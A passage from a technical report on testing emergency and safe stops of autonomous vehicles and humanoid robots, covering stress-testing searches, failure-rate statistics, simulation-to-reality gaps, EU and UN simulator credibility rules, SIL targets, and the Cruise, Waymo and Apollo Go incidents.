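Lee's team used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all the aircraft received conflicting messages and ended up with the same instruction, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, but the search found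 it without using information about the system's internal workings.

These percentages are not accident rates, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision and the opponent then chose the worst plausible behaviour. Other researchers simulated nearly six million random encounters using a later prototype and found that the probability of a near collision was about 1.7 in 10,000. A search that finds no failure also does not prove that a system is safe. Lee and colleagues point out that in the other 82 encounters, a near collision may have been impossible or the search may have missed it.

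The definition of failure matters as much as the search. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for collisions between a simulated car and pedestrians at a crossing. In two of three scenarios the pedestrian was to blame, so the collisions gave the designers no information about how to improve the car. In the third, the search exposed a weakness in the car, which ignored people until they were on the road. For a safe stop, engineers could count only failures that a better fallback controller would have avoided, but they would then need a way to determine what a better controller could have done.

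Koren's team also tried two kinds of opponent, one using a neural network and the other an older search method. The neural network needed less than 1% as many simulation steps in two scenarios and 43% as many in the third. But the older method's totals count 100 repeated searches, run to make its results reliable, so the difference for a single search is much smaller.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search also tends to find the same failure repeatedly and to produce failures that nothing could have prevented. They added knowledge about driving to the opponent's reward and found a wider range of failures. For robots with learned controllers, *ROBOGATE* (2026) varies settings that stay fixed during each run, instead of sequences of events, and concentrates its tests on the boundary between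 success and failure.

Lee's team developed a variant that runs two versions of a system side by side and looks for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. In 2,700 encounters, this search found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that the older system avoided, and 39 with the older system that ACAS X avoided. A robot maker could use the same method to check whether a new stop controller fails in situations that the old one handled.

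### How many runs are enough?

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision-avoidance system and distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A search helps with the first two, but estimating the probability requires runs that represent the machine's normal use.

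Suppose a stop succeeds in all of n independent runs. If the true probability of failure were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of about

p ≤ 3/n

After 300 successful stops without a failure, an engineer can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 100. A claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of runs, so the same claim needs about 47,000 runs. Testing 30,000 stops on a physical humanoid is not feasible, but in simulation, at ten simulated seconds each, they take 83 hours at normal speed, or 50 minutes on 100 computers.

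The fleet of 1,000 vehicles with a sensitive alarm makes about 11 stops a day, needed or not. Even if only 1 stop in 10,000 failed, the fleet would have a failed stop about every two and a half years.

The bound also depends on several conditions that are easy to break:

- *The runs must be independent.* Sun's 7,339 states came from 54 runs of the task, so they contain far less information than 7,339 unrelated states would.
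- *The runs must resemble actual use.* Thirty thousand stops on a dry, level floor give no bound for a wet ramp.
- *The controller must stay the same.* If engineers find a failure and fix it, the earlier runs tested a different controller. Strictly, the count starts again from zero.

Targeted sampling breaks the second condition on purpose. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common each condition is in use. Suppose a robot meets a slippery floor in 1% of its stops, but a test devotes 500 of 1,000 runs to slippery floors. Of those, 50 fail. Of the 500 runs on normal floors, one fails. The raw failure rate is 5.1%, which is far too high. Weighting each group by how often it occurs gives

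0.01 × 50/500 + 0.99 × 1/500 ≈ 0.3%

Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. (PRISM uses the same name for choosing its training data, but it doesn't calculate a failure rate.) After the correction, about two-thirds of the estimate comes from the one failure on a normal floor, so most of the remaining uncertainty is there. The next thousand runs should therefore be on normal floors, even though slippery ones produce far more failures.

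Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose the same kind of sum as a measure for driverless cars, the *probability of failure per scenario*. It is the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its real operating conditions:

θ = θ₁·Op₁ + θ₂·Op₂ + … + θₙ·Opₙ

Each θᵢ is the failure rate in one class of scenario, and Opᵢ is that class's share of real operation. Readers can't calculate the overall failure rate from a test report that leaves out these shares, even if it covers every class. The shares are hard to measure, and Zhao's team notes that they change over time, for instance when a city builds new roads.

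The measure also helps engineers decide where to look for faults. Suppose a stop controller has one fault, which appears in only one of ten classes, and engineers divide 1,000 tests equally among the classes. The class with the fault gets 100 tests. If that class makes up 1% of real use, 1,000 random samples of real use would include only about ten such cases, so dividing the tests equally is more likely to find the fault. If it makes up 40%, random sampling would include about 400 cases and be more likely to find it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A well-designed search can find many faults of this kind, but fixing them makes the machine hardly any safer.

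### Comparing simulated and real failure rates

All of these calculations give the failure rate inside the simulator. Zhao's team suggests a way to check it against a smaller number of real tests. The simulator passes if

Pr( |θ̂_s − θ̂_r| < ε ) > 1 − α

where θ̂_s and θ̂_r are the failure rates estimated from simulated and real tests, ε is the largest difference the engineers will accept, and α is now the accepted chance of a larger one.

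The worked example uses invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points. The measured difference is only 1.15 points, but both rates are uncertain estimates, and the probability that the true difference is within the limit is 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the probability to 91%, which is still too low. The simulator narrowly passes only after the engineers improve it so that it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios.

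The engineers then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and obtain a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. This range is precise but describes only the simulator. The road tests gave 3.4%, and the engineers had accepted a difference of up to two points. More simulated runs would narrow the range without bringing it closer to the true rate on the road.

The check is weakest for the rare failures that matter most. If 500 real stops and 2,000 simulated ones all succeed, both observed failure rates are zero. But the true failure rate of the real machine could be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, and the simulator might be unable to reproduce the cause. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that confidence in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and of its development. Equal failure rates can also have different causes. A simulated humanoid might fail one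 stop in 50 because its foot slips, while the real one fails equally often because a motor responds late.

Real tests are expensive, so *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses cheap simulated runs to choose which tests to run on the target system. The program compares the two sets of results among similar scenarios. It relies heavily on the simulator where a bad result there usually goes with a bad result on the target, but where the two are unrelated, it largely ignores the simulator and predicts from the target tests alone. It also favours scenarios unlike any already tested, so that it doesn't use all its tests on one kind of failure.

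With the same number of target tests, the method found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives. In one of the four experiments, the target was a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, and the program could use 2,000 simulated runs. In two others, the target was itself a simulation. None of the experiments tested a safe stop, but the method would suit such a test. For a humanoid, it could pick a few dozen stops to perform on the robot, with a harness to catch it. These stops would start from states where the corrected prediction is poor and no similar state has been tested.

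## Why can a stop that works in simulation fail on real hardware?

A simulator can be wrong about a stop because it uses a wrong value or because it leaves out part of the real machine. Even modest errors in two values can turn a pass into a serious failure. In simulation, the van that lost its lidar at 15 metres per second stopped in 35.6 metres, 9.4 metres short of the pedestrian crossing. Suppose the real van takes 0.8 seconds to respond instead of 0.5, and its brakes manage only 2 m/s² instead of 4. It then needs

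d = 15 × 0.8 + 15²/(2 × 2) ≈ 68.3 metres

The real van drives over the crossing at about 35 km/h. The slower response adds 4.5 of the extra 32.6 metres, and the weaker brakes add the other 28.1. The van stops clear of the crossing, so a test that checked only its final position would pass it. But it takes 8.3 seconds to stop, so it misses the 6-second deadline.

### Friction and contact

Simulators often represent the grip between two surfaces as a single number, but real grip changes from one metre to the next with water, dust and wear. Less grip nearly always makes a car's stop worse, but a test by Sun and colleagues shows that too much grip can be the greater danger for a walking robot.

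They took a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current state, and changed one physical property of the simulated robot or floor at a time:

| Change in the simulator | Unstoppable states recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8% |
| Joint damping, lower or higher | 88.2% |
| Motor gains, lower or higher | 88.0% |
| Friction, lower | 86.5% |
| Friction, higher | 74.7% |

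(The gains determine how strongly a motor reacts to an error in its joint's position or speed.)

The team attributes the failure to the robot tipping over. When its fallback controller brakes hard on an ordinary floor, the feet slip slightly, which uses up some of the robot's energy of motion. On a very grippy floor, the feet stay fixed while the body keeps moving, so the robot pivots over the edge of its feet. By a rough calculation, a rigid robot with its centre of mass 80 cm above the floor and 15 cm behind its toes topples forward if its feet stop dead while it is moving faster than about 0.53 metres per second, which is a slow walk. A real robot can bend its knees or take a step to stay upright.

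Higher friction also raised the share of unstoppable states from 30.5% to 36.8%. If the monitor recognised the original failures as well as before, it missed more than nine out of ten of the new ones. It had learned which postures lead to a collision or a fall on an ordinary floor, but the floor's friction cannot be worked out from posture alone. The test took place entirely in simulation, so it does not show how often this would happen on a real floor, but it does show that a monitor can tolerate errors in several properties and still fail badly because of an error in another.

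### Actuators and sensors

Simulated brakes can deliver the requested force instantly and indefinitely, but real brakes take time to build up pressure, fade when they get hot and change as the pads wear. Robot motors also respond late, and a weak battery limits how fast they can turn.

A delay does more harm to a humanoid than to a car. In the simple balance model used earlier, a fall already under way grows by about 42% in a tenth of a second, so a motor that responds that much later than in simulation has to correct a much bigger error. A car at 15 metres per second travels another 1.5 metres in the same time, which a modest safety margin can cover.

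Sensors are harder to simulate than brakes because their errors depend on their surroundings. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test driverless cars, participants named lighting, shadows, materials and reflections among the effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce. For example, a wet road can reflect a car's headlights, but a simulator that treats the road as a matt surface will leave that reflection out of the sensor data it sends to the software.

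Even the software may differ between the simulation and the car. The companies shrink neural networks to fit the car's computer, for instance by storing numbers with less precision or by removing connections. The smaller network can behave differently, so the companies test it in simulation again. Safe-stop tests run only on the original network do not cover the software that is in the car.

### Faults nobody modelled

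Many simulators don't model wiring. They can represent a lidar that sends no data, but not a corroded connector that cuts off both the lidar and the radar because they share a plug.

Power faults can be just as hard to foresee, and a simulation that assumes a perfect power supply won't show them. Suppose the van brakes and steers hard at the same moment, and the two motors draw so much current that the voltage dips and the main computer restarts. If the restart takes 20 seconds, the van travels 300 metres at 15 metres per second unless a separate fallback controller takes over.

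A large current can weld together the metal contacts of a relay, the electrically operated switch that cuts power to a machine. The relay then stays closed when the emergency-stop circuit signals it to open. The software has given the right command and the simulator records a successful stop, but the real machine keeps moving.

### People's reactions

In the van's test, the simulated driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and stops 8.1 metres from the van. At 15 metres per second, a car covers that distance in just over half a second, so a real driver who took 2.1 seconds to react because they were looking at the radio would hit the van.

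A single error can also make the stop safer for one person and more dangerous for another. If the van brakes at only 2 m/s², the driver behind has more room and stops 36 metres away, but the pedestrian on the crossing is in much more danger. Engineers therefore can't assume that a pessimistic braking value makes the whole test pessimistic.

People also adapt to how a machine behaves. Drivers who often see a driverless van stop for no obvious reason may start to overtake it, and a simulation that gives drivers fixed habits will not reproduce this change.

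### How often do simulation and reality agree?

The most direct check is to run the same scenarios in simulation and on real hardware. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont et al., 2020) used a simulator to find safe and unsafe encounters between a driverless car and a pedestrian, then repeated a selection with a real car on a test track. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, but only 62.5% of the unsafe ones were unsafe there. These percentages could come from as few as 15 and 8 cases, and they describe one past test of one car and one simulator, so they don't establish a general rate.

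A false-safe error, in which a stop succeeds in simulation but fails on the track, is more serious than the reverse, which only wastes some track time. 93.3% of simulated successes also succeeded on the track, so about one in 15 was a false-safe error. If the van passed 300 of its 320 simulated runs and the same rate applied, about 20 of those 300 would fail on a real road.

The overall agreement rate does not show this difference. Suppose engineers run 100 scenarios both in simulation and on a track, and 10 fail in each, but only two of the failures are the same. The failure rates are identical and 84% of the outcomes agree, yet the simulator predicted only two of the ten real failures. A useful report therefore gives the agreement rate separately for simulated passes and simulated failures.

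More recently, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared four kinds of test with different mixes of real and simulated parts: software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality (which combines real and virtual surroundings) and fully real driving. The tests used a small vehicle with a camera and lidar, and a digital copy of it. The vehicle drove indoors past real obstacles under two kinds of driving software, one made of separate modules and the other a single network from sensor to steering.

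The first two set-ups simplified important aspects of motion and sensing, while mixed reality made perception more realistic without making the vehicle less safe or harder to control. This suggests that driving a real vehicle among purely virtual traffic tests the brakes well in a safe stop but tests perception poorly. A small vehicle indoors can't show how tyres behave at motorway speed or how rain affects a lidar.

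The practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* likewise found that evidence from simulation and development does not always transfer to vehicles in service. Their accounts draw on experience at several companies and do not measure how often this happens. They thought that whether a simulator is realistic enough depends on its purpose. For example, a crude image of a pedestrian may be enough to test whether the fallback controller takes over in time, but not to test whether the camera detects that pedestrian at dusk.

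*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) similarly argues that improving a simulator's score on a measure of realism is useful only if that measure has an established connection to the claim about real performance. For instance, more lifelike camera images would not improve a prediction of the van's stopping distance if the error is in the simulated brakes.

Engineers also need to measure the same quantity in both settings, which Meng's team did not do in its tests of falling humanoids.

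### What calibration and randomisation can repair

Calibration means adjusting the values in a simulator until its results match measurements. It works well if the simulator already includes the right causes and each cause affects the measurements differently.

Engineers cannot calibrate both the braking delay and the deceleration in a simulation from one measured stop, because different pairs of values can give the same stopping distance. If a van stops in 35.6 metres from 15 metres per second, the delay could be 0.5 seconds with braking of 4 m/s², or 0.8 seconds with braking of 4.76 m/s². From 30 metres per second, the first pair predicts a stop in 127.5 metres and the second in 118.5. Engineers who calibrated at one speed could therefore be 9 metres out at the other without any sign of a problem. They could find out which pair is right by measuring a second stop at a different speed, or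 by using a sensor to record when the brakes begin to act.

In *domain randomisation*, engineers vary friction, delays and other properties at random during the simulated runs instead of looking for the one correct value, so the controller or monitor has to cope with the whole range. Sun and colleagues use this method to limit errors in their simulated stops. It suits properties that engineers can't measure in advance or that change from day to day.

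When friction is varied in simulation, the range must include the real floor's value. By default, Sun's team varied friction between 0.7 and 1.3. Recognition dropped sharply in the test that raised friction, using a range that extended to 2.0. A wider default range would include higher-friction floors, but could also make the controller more cautious on ordinary ones.

A monitor also can't respond to a property it can't detect. Suppose a robot in a certain posture can stop on vinyl but tips over on rubber, and half the simulated floors are rubber. A monitor that receives only the posture will learn a 50% chance of success, which is wrong on both floors. Adding more random floors does not help, but a foot sensor that measures grip might.

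Finally, neither method can correct a value that the model does not contain. For example, a simulator that does not model a relay has no setting for a stuck one. *In the Driver's Seat* reports a similar limit for newer techniques such as 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds realistic scenes from photographs. These techniques can reduce the differences between simulation and reality but not yet remove them, and they still have difficulty with materials, reflections and objects that change shape.

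### How the EU assesses a simulator

A manufacturer that wants to use simulation results for an EU approval has to show that its simulator is credible. The European Commission sets out what to examine in its 2022 regulation, and its 2026 amendment leaves that part unchanged. The regulation does not prescribe a strict order, but for the van the work would go roughly like this:

1. *Define the purpose.* The manufacturer describes the simulation tools, their assumptions and their limits. It also justifies how far simulated and real results may differ. For example, it might use the simulator to predict stopping distances to within 2 metres on dry, level roads.
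2. *Decide how much depends on it.* The manufacturer considers how badly people could be hurt if the simulator were wrong, and how much the results influence the driving system. Some tools need the full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about those in between.
3. *Control the versions, data and staff.* The manufacturer stores every version that produced results for the approval and traces each result to its set-up. It also documents its staff's training. The authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its team's expertise with its own.
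4. *Verify the calculations.* Engineers look for programming mistakes and estimate numerical errors, such as those from time steps that are too long. They then change each input slightly to find out which ones matter most. For the van, a 10% higher speed adds 6.7 metres to the stop, 10% weaker braking adds 3.1 and a 10% longer delay adds 0.75.
5. *Validate against reality.* Engineers choose what to compare, such as the van's position over time or the moment it starts to brake. They compare simulated and real results and check whether the match meets the threshold they set.
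6. *Work out the uncertainty.* If the delay could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds and the braking from 3.5 to 4.5 m/s², the van stops in 31 to 41 metres. The manufacturer adds a safety margin to suit that range.
7. *Hand over the evidence.* A "simulation handbook" contains all of this. The authority assesses it and may also run physical tests of the complete set of tools.

The result is a set of conditions under which the manufacturer may use the simulator. The van's simulator might qualify for dry, level roads but not for wet hills.

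The procedure's main strength is that it makes manufacturers state their assumptions. However, it sets no minimum accuracy, and *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes it as general and qualitative, aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour. The regulation also calls for enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way outside them. No finite set of tests can guarantee that, and the friction result shows that predictions can abruptly become less accurate outside the usual range.

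The other main criticism in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* is that the EU rules and four other frameworks were designed for single models, not many models working together. Suppose the simulated lidar, computer and brakes each respond 0.1 seconds too early. Each error might be within its own tolerance, but together they make the simulated response 0.3 seconds too early, which is the whole difference between the van's simulated and real response. The EU regulation lets a manufacturer validate the integrated system or its parts. The authority has the right to test the whole system, and it would be sensible to do so.

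### How the 2026 UN rules assess a simulator

After the June vote on the UN rules, UN News (2026) reported that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers also have to show that their track and road tests are credible. This is reasonable, since a track test on perfect asphalt can be as misleading as a poor simulation.

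*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London, gives the most detailed description of the steps, as they stood in the draft before the vote. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and so has an interest in demanding rules. Under the draft, the manufacturer first documents the purpose, assumptions, limits and sources of uncertainty of its simulation tools. It estimates the numerical errors, reviews the validation results and explains any differences between simulated and real tests. The draft requires the quality of the simulation to match the risk rather than meet a fixed level of realism, so a simulator for testing an emergency stop would need stronger evidence than one for testing a parking display.

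The authority then decides whether the tests and evidence are suitable. It may also ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft.

In GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), the European Commission suggests guidance that would also let the authority run its confirmatory tests virtually, within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. SAE's proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *Confirmatory testing/approval of manufacturer's scenarios* (2026) describes the purpose of such tests as verifying that the manufacturer's tests were accurate.

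Both texts are proposed guidance, not rules. If an authority repeats the van's stop in the manufacturer's own simulator, it can confirm that the manufacturer reported the result correctly. But if the simulated brakes are too strong, the repeat will have the same error, so the authority needs at least some physical stops for comparison.

### Tests that still need hardware

The most basic test is to stop the machine and measure how long it takes and how far it travels. For an industrial arm, this means trying different speeds, loads and reaches, because a heavy part at the end of an outstretched arm takes longer to stop. Three values of each make 27 combinations. A humanoid also has to be tested at different points in its stride.

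Engineers need to measure each stop repeatedly. If they measure ten stops and the conditions stay the same, the next stop still has a 1 in 11 chance of being longer than all ten. So they need to add a margin to the longest measurement and keep measuring.

Stops on slopes also need real tests. Brakes that slow a car by 4 m/s² on level ground slow it by only about 2.5 m/s² on a 15% downhill ramp, so the braking distance from 30 km/h grows from 8.7 metres to 13.6. The European Commission's 2026 amendment includes a test in which a car with automated valet parking has to stop for an object the size of the smallest road user it can detect. Testers place the object in up to eight positions, including on ramps, just after ramps and behind curves. The car should continue when they remove it.

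*Hardware-in-the-loop fault injection* tests the wiring and electronics. Engineers put switches on the wires between the real computer and the simulated vehicle, then break a connection, short-circuit it or lower the voltage during a run. Testing two faults on each of 40 wires at five different moments requires 400 runs, which take just over three hours at 30 seconds each. These tests can reveal that the computer restarts when the voltage dips, but they do not test the brakes unless the brakes are connected too.

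Each part of an emergency-stop circuit needs its own test. The circuit often has two relays in series, so either one can cut the power. If one relay sticks, the other still stops the machine, and a person who presses the button won't notice the fault. If the second relay then sticks too, the machine has no emergency stop. A better test bypasses one relay at a time and checks that the other cuts the power. Many circuits also monitor their relays and prevent a restart if one has not opened.

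The time between tests matters because a hidden fault can remain until the next one. If a part fails at a rate λ per hour and someone tests it every T hours, the average chance that it has already failed when the machine needs it is about

λ·T/2

For a part that fails once in a million hours, this is 0.44% with a yearly test and 0.037% with a monthly one.

Brakes need to be tested both for how well they slow the machine and for whether they hold it. One way to test holding is to run a joint's motor against the closed brake and check that the joint does not move.

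Engineers have to repeat the relevant tests after wear, repairs and software updates. A vehicle can also record how quickly it slows during ordinary driving, which helps detect brake wear. If the van's deceleration under a full braking command has fallen from 4 to 3.6 m/s², it needs another 3.1 metres to stop, and the fallback controller should allow for that until a mechanic replaces the pads. An update to the AI controller can affect stopping even if the fallback controller stays the same, because the machine may now be moving faster or reaching further when a stop begins.

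### Does 99% detection satisfy SIL 2?

*Safety integrity levels* (SILs) describe how reliable a safety function has to be. They come from IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, and range from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The standard sets separate limits for safety functions that act at most once a year and for those that act more often or continuously:

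| Level | Rare use: chance of failing when needed | Frequent use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 to 10 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.01 to 0.1 in a million |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.001 to 0.01 in a million |

Sun and colleagues write that a reliability above 99% in detecting hazards and intervening "fundamentally satisfies" the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. At its most cautious setting, their monitor recognised 99.38% of unstoppable states in simulation, according to the paper's table (the text gives 99.73%). The resulting miss rate of 0.62% falls within the SIL 2 band for rare use. But use may not be rare here, because their humanoid mostly enters unstoppable states when it picks up or puts down an object, which is part of its normal work.

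If an unstoppable state arises only once an hour, the monitor misses

1 × 0.0062 = 0.0062 per hour

The SIL 2 limit for frequent use is a one-in-a-million chance of dangerous failure per hour. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, the monitor's failure rate is about 6,000 times the limit, or roughly one miss per week of round-the-clock work. With the higher figure of 99.73%, it would still be 2,700 times the limit.

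In defence of the claim, one could argue that a miss does harm only if the robot has to stop at that moment. Suppose a stop command arrives at random once in 1,000 hours and the robot spends 28% of its time in unstoppable states, about the share in the team's simulated data. The dangerous rate is then 0.001 × 0.28 × 0.0062, or about 1.7 in a million per hour, which is much closer to the limit. This estimate assumes that the robot avoids harm whenever the monitor recognises the danger, which requires a safe alternative to stopping. It also assumes that the simulator's labels are right and that the floor is no grippier than usual.

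The accuracy figure is also the share of individual states classified correctly, whereas a rate per hour requires a count of dangerous episodes. The monitor could reach the same accuracy by recognising every dangerous grasp a moment late, or by missing one completely and recognising all the others.

A SIL also covers more than detection. The standard limits which hardware designs can reach each level, depending on how many faults they tolerate and how many they detect by themselves. It also sets rules for how engineers specify, write, review, test and change the software. The level applies to the whole safety function, so the sensors, the computer, the fallback controller and the motors all count towards the failure rate. The control electronics in the Siemens emergency-stop design that Ding's team cites have a failure rate well within the limit, but a humanoid that used them could still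 miss SIL 2 because of its monitor.

It would be very hard to prove by testing alone that a monitor meets the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years for one robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots could do it in about four months of continuous work, but only if nobody changed the software during that time.

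## What have stops by driverless cars on public roads shown?

A driverless car that stops deliberately on a public road can look just like one that is stuck. In a test, the engineer knows why the machine stopped, but after a stop on a public road, people have to work out the reason from company filings, police statements and news reports.

### A second movement: Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a car with a human driver. The human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened next from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. The times run from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

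- *0 seconds:* The car hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, having only just begun to brake. A front wheel then runs over her.
- *1.78 seconds:* The car comes to a standstill with her underneath.
- *1.83 seconds:* It moves off again to pull over.
- *Within 5 seconds:* Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car, which is already moving.
- *5.8 seconds:* The software responds to a slipping wheel, caused by the pedestrian's legs, and starts to slow the car.
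- *8.8 seconds:* The car stops for good. It has dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Both stops were deliberate, and the movement between them was a minimal risk manoeuvre. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either kept the car in place or pulled it out of traffic, depending on the type and apparent severity of the impact. In this case it wrongly registered a side impact and pulled the car over. The investigators found no failed hardware or software, so this was a functional insufficiency in ISO's sense. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her as far as 30 metres.

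The pedestrian was severely injured. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet. It then recalled the software in 950 vehicles and issued an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. Cruise's first report to NHTSA, filed the day after the crash, did not mention the dragging.

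Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate was below one in 10 million would take 30 million miles without such a collision. A simulator could have tested the situation directly, provided the test did not end when the car first stopped. The engineer would start with the car at a standstill and a person beneath it, give the collision software incorrect data about which side was hit, and check that the wheels did not turn until somebody cleared the car to move.

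Cruise says it ran extensive simulations of comparable situations after the crash, but its recall report mentions none from before it. According to Koopman, Cruise staff used terms such as "unrealistic" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through such an impact. He argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

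Koopman also recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks a lane. He suspects that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic led the designers to have the car move soon after a collision. Waiting seems clearly right when someone may be under the car, but it works only if a remote operator answers.

### A queue for remote help: San Francisco, December 2025

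On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Some also ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may cross, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that these requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

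Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the others, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

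Many of these stops were neither breakdowns nor safe stops, because a car waiting for confirmation had stopped on purpose, but not in a place chosen as safe to stay in. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo says its total also includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company ordered its fleet to pull over and park later that day, which is closer to a safe stop.

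The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It describes three emergencies in which Waymo cars got in the way:

- At 2.20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews through.
- An ambulance sent out at 5.14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late.
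- A fire crew on its way to a burning building met a Waymo car that was blocking the whole street. Ten minutes after first calling Waymo's hotline, a dispatcher was still on hold.

City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 blocked public transport, in one case delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA says that its records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

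Most of the 42 reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending a service stops new trips but does not remove the cars already on the road. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager told a city hearing in March that the company had not cancelled trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

A test with one car would not reveal this problem, because a single request gets a quick reply. Suppose 20 assistants are on duty and each request takes a minute, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If the fleet sends 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. (Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, but it declined to tell the hearing how many operators it has for each car.)

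Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars no longer need to ask for help at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent the same queue from forming, although it also removes a human check at the junction. It does not help with other city-wide events, such as an earthquake, and the message needs a working connection. In a post for Stanford CIS, Bryant Walker Smith points out that if the power cut had also taken down wireless communications, the cars would have had no remote assistance. He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, want emergency plans to cover what happens when communications fail or when remote assistants and retrieval crews are overwhelmed.

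A simulation could have exposed the problem by putting several hundred cars in one city, switching off a third of the traffic lights and limiting the number of remote assistants. It should also send ambulances and fire engines through the same streets and measure their delays, because a car can pass every test of its own safety while blocking an ambulance. Waymo's filing and public account describe software updates and training but no such simulation.

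San Francisco has asked regulators to make companies rehearse their emergency plans with city agencies, on paper and, if an agency requests it, on the road. These exercises would also test the hotline. SFMTA describes a failure in June 2025 similar to the one during the power cut, although Waymo called the circumstances of the power cut a "novel challenge". SFMTA says that in June dispatchers made five calls over 38 minutes without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

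### A hundred cars at once: Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police blamed a "system failure", and Reuters (2026) quotes a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 cars. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars did not pull over, and that some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

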